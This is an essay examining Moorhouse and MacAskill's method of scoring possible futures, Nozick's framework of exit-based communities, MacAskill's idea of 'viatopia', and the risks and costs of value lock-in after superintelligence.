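Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how much value a world loses on a scale where near-term extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is an exceptionally good outcome, at the 99.99th percentile. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. For example, if a guarantee of common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. They call a future a "eutopia" if its value is at least 0.9 and "mostly-great" if it is at least 0.5.

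Their conclusion therefore alarmingly implies that, if common-sense utopia falls far enough short of eutopia, people should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of that wonderful world. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), their summary, considers even worse odds, with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken, which would take very good arguments to justify.

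### How much damage can one flaw do?

They argue that a single flaw may be enough to spoil a future. They suggest that a future's value is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free people who are all copies of one another would score high on the first two and very low on diversity. If five factors are each 0.8, the value is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If one of them drops to 0.1, the value falls to about 0.04, even though the factors still average 0.66.

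| The five factors | Multiplied | Averaged | Multiplied, but no flaw can cost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Four at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

In the last column, a factor of 0 halves the value of the future instead of wiping it out, so a world that is perfect except for one terrible flaw still counts as mostly great. The result therefore depends on how much damage one flaw can do, and anyone who simply multiplies the factors has assumed that one flaw can wipe out all the value.

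Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with a comparison to individual lives. Someone who has everything except relief from chronic pain or depression may have a level of well-being closer to the average than to the best. But by their measure, someone whose life is worth a tenth of the best should be willing to swap it for a 10 percent chance of the best life and a 90 percent chance of death. Few people in pain would do that. Most of the elderly hospital patients in the study Bostrom cites would give up little or none of their remaining time, even for excellent health. Multiplication seems too harsh for individual lives. It works better for a future that contains the wrong kind of being, since no amount of freedom or variety would make a galaxy good if it were filled with machines that feel nothing.

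The model also treats the factors as independent. If each of the five is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 percent of the others is worth only about 0.48. But people who think clearly about the treatment of animals will probably think more clearly about digital minds too. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17, even though the average of each factor would be the same. Moorhouse makes the same general point in a reply to readers.

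### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a moral view fussy if few futures would be mostly great by its standards, and easygoing if many would.

On a linear view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the best possible future, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost the best way, since the best uses may be far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have done it, but they suspect that other kinds of mind could have experiences that differ in value even more.

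Many people would prefer to say that extra goods matter less and less, so that value has a ceiling. This view is usually demanding, even though it sounds easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity adds a tiny amount to an enormous total. Within that small range, each extra good adds almost as much value as the one before, just as a millionaire values one extra dollar about as much as the next.

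The ceiling might apply only to what humanity adds. If one happy solar system gets us more than halfway to it, someone who counts good and bad separately, on matching scales, must accept that one miserable solar system gets us more than halfway to the worst. It takes little happiness to satisfy this view, but its limit on suffering is almost impossible to meet, because a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would fail to be mostly great if it used a single star's worth of resources for something bad.

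Many different futures would be nearly ideal if people subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on this view, a future with a million galaxies of good and a million of bad would be worthless, but adding one happy solar system would make it nearly ideal. A reader of their summary proposed multiplying average well-being by a number that levels off as the population grows, so that one more solar system would hardly matter. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but replied that such a view would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

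People who are unsure which view is right could average the views' scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with a linear view and two views that have ceilings, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia narrowly counts as mostly great. But this method sets the best feasible future at 1 on every view, however large the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought. The part that people could affect was more than a billion times larger. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight, which is absurd.

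That is a good objection, but the alternatives lead to conflicting conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bold plan has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The cautious plan comes out slightly ahead under one of the two methods they find most plausible, and the bold plan comes out far ahead under the other. With so much disagreement about the method, the calculation gives people very little reason to choose the bold plan.

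### Wonderful for everyone in it

A common-sense utopia that scored 0.0001 would still contain a hundred billion people with wonderful lives. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse concedes that his way of scoring futures has a "missing mood", because it makes such a world sound barren even though its joy and freedom would be real.

The examples also differ in whether anyone is worse off. If a happy civilisation stays small or leaves distant galaxies empty, nobody in it is worse off, and on Narveson's principle there may be no loss. If the civilisation owns digital minds and neglects them, or designs children to be blissful and friendless when friendship is good for people, somebody has a worse life than they could have had. Anyone who wants the future to be good for its inhabitants has much more reason to worry about neglected minds and badly designed children than about empty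 galaxies.

Gambles are also a strange way to measure what is good for people. If extinction would come in a few hundred years, the risk falls mostly on descendants who would otherwise have had wonderful lives. Much of the gain goes to extra people who would exist only in a larger civilisation. Nobody faces the whole gamble, so nobody can work out its value from their own interests. Two people might also agree about how good common-sense utopia is but choose differently because one dislikes risk more.

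Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on some moral views, certain futures cannot be compared. Someone may think a world of monasteries and a world of laboratories would both be excellent, without thinking that either is better or that they are exactly equal.

### Communities that people can leave

People who disagree could live in different communities, each pursuing its own ideal, as Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains his starting point, which is that no two people would most like to live in exactly the same world. Nozick listed many people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Edmund Hillary, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all.

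He began with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it can do the same and leave. If you make yourself an absolute monarch, your subjects will imagine the same world without you and move there. The worlds that last are those whose members cannot imagine a better world that would also last. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) describes the result as a competitive market for membership.

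In the real world, communities could have any rules their members accepted. One might be socialist, another monastic, and some very strict. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the state's only jobs would be to stop communities from attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* presents the search for a utopia as a process of discovery, since people can try communities and abandon the failures.

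Superintelligence would make some of this easier. Leaving is hard today because a person may lose her job and her house, and may know little about where she is going. Machines could build her a new house and describe ten thousand communities to her, but they could not replace her friends or make her parents speak to her again if they stopped because she left.

Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* discusses a harder problem, that of children. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn what the alternatives are, but he saw that a strict community might not want its young to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. Sending state inspectors into the school overrides the community, but without them the right to leave will mean little to an 18-year-old who has never heard of anywhere else. At technological maturity, parents might even design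 a child who is incapable of wanting to leave.

This weakens MacAskill's hopeful prediction, in a note to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), that free choice under a similar arrangement would lead the best societies to win out over time. Suppose each couple in a strict community has four children, and nine in ten of the children stay. The community would grow by 80 percent a generation, so a thousand members would become about 357,000 after ten generations, even if no outsider ever wanted to join.

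Somebody would also have to enforce the framework. A Thousand Nations points out that communities affect one another and need some way to settle disputes. Nozick claimed that his framework was "equivalent to the minimal state", which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas quotes this claim in *E pluribus plurum* and rejects it. The school example suggests that Kukathas is right, because a state that made sure every child knew about the alternatives would have to do much more than a minimal state does.

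Nozick's framework lets people disagree about how to live, but it couldn't stay neutral about everything. Suppose one community runs a million digital minds and considers them its property. Whether they have a right to leave depends on whether they count as persons, and the state has to decide that for everyone. It also has to decide who owns which planets before anyone can found a community on them.

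Abundance would make compromise easier. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose idea of "Paretopia" MacAskill mentions, argues that everyone could get vastly more of what they want by working together. Most people would then care much more about getting some share than about getting a larger one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who want it to be radically different. These two groups could perhaps divide the galaxies. But dividing them would not satisfy someone who thinks owning a conscious being is an atrocity, because she would object to it in other people's galaxies too.

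### A stop on the way

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small island. A reader in the discussion thread replied that society is more like a ship already at sea. The reader thinks the crew will probably miss the island, so they should work on improving the ship.

MacAskill has a somewhat similar plan. He thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a society that could find out. A viatopia is an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People could work toward one without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education. MacAskill defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.

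MacAskill prefers this to choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, because past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. He also prefers it to Popper's piecemeal reform, which he thinks would give people too little guidance when superintelligence raised many huge problems at once, such as whether to speed up AI to get cures sooner or slow it down to gain time for thought.

MacAskill bases his own guidance on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that people should reflect on their values, keep many futures possible and organise debates so that better arguments win over time.

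In a reply to the essay, David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The comparison with education is a partial answer, since peace and knowledge help with almost any aim. Mathers also notes that MacAskill does not mention the concentration of power or wealth. Another reader suggests relying on markets, with taxes and limits on monopoly. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that a market outcome can be efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, even if one person thrives and eight billion are miserable.

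Wei Dai raises the deeper problem that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A Calvinist and a utilitarian may both want the better argument to win, but they will expect different arguments to win and may not agree on who should judge. They could still agree to keep talking and leave each other alone in the meantime, but that would not ensure that they reached the right answer.

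### Lock-in

Viatopia depends on people being able to change course. Lock-in is a state in which they can no longer change their society's values or institutions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the word awkward because a ruler might be able to change the laws but never want to. He prefers the definition given by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which some aspect of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes for it remain likely.

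In the past, rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and nobody could build an institution that would reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. MacAskill describes several technologies that could remove these limits:

- A government could set a superintelligence to enforce a constitution. It could store copies in several places and sometimes reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever people disagreed about the American constitution.
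- Rulers could live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.
- Parents or rulers could design the next generation to approve of the present order.
- People could edit their own minds so that no evidence would ever shake their faith or their politics.

The hopeful accounts present long life and adjustable minds as benefits. Both would be good for people in many ways, but they could also make a society's mistakes permanent, and the people living with those mistakes might be perfectly content.

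Lock-in can also happen gradually. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Ten periods, each twice as long as the last, would total 10,230 years. But if the leaders had a 90 percent chance of keeping power through each period, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of keeping it through all ten.

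MacAskill hopes to put the same process to good use. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month and use that time to decide whether to pause for another. Countries could write a constitution that lasts a year, then renegotiate it. One reader objected that a series of longer-lasting constitutions might itself gradually lead to lock-in. Another warned that opponents would see the first month's pause as the start of an indefinite one.

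### What open options would cost

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that countries delay settling space, put expiry dates on major laws and slow down the intelligence explosion. People now alive might lose very little if space settlement were delayed. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but people could have a common-sense utopia long before they needed most of it. The main danger is that one country would break an agreement to wait and use the extra resources to dominate the rest.

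Slowing down AI would do much more harm if superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. If a one-month pause delayed the cures by a month, up to five million people would die waiting for them, at the present death rate. A country that paused might also fall behind one that didn't. MacAskill thinks cooperation is possible because neither the United States nor China would want changes fast enough to threaten its own leaders, and neither could hide a sudden acceleration for long.

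In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could easily lock in its own values. MacAskill recognises a similar danger in a single project building superintelligence, so he wants either several companies or democratic countries to share control, or a fully global project. Sharing control among more parties would make a takeover harder, but it would also make it harder to agree on when to stop.

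Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Expiry dates can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, an international satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But protections would expire too. Someone who lived for 1,400 years under a law with a twenty-year limit would see it come up for renewal 70 times. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of passing, the law would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving them all.

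That law might ban the ownership of digital minds or guarantee humans their small share of a vast economy. People in a weak position would want such laws to be permanent. MacAskill also accepts some lock-in, since he wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. A permanent right to leave one's community would keep more futures open than it closed, but a permanent rule about which machines count as persons would be much riskier, because people might have to write it before they knew which machines were conscious.
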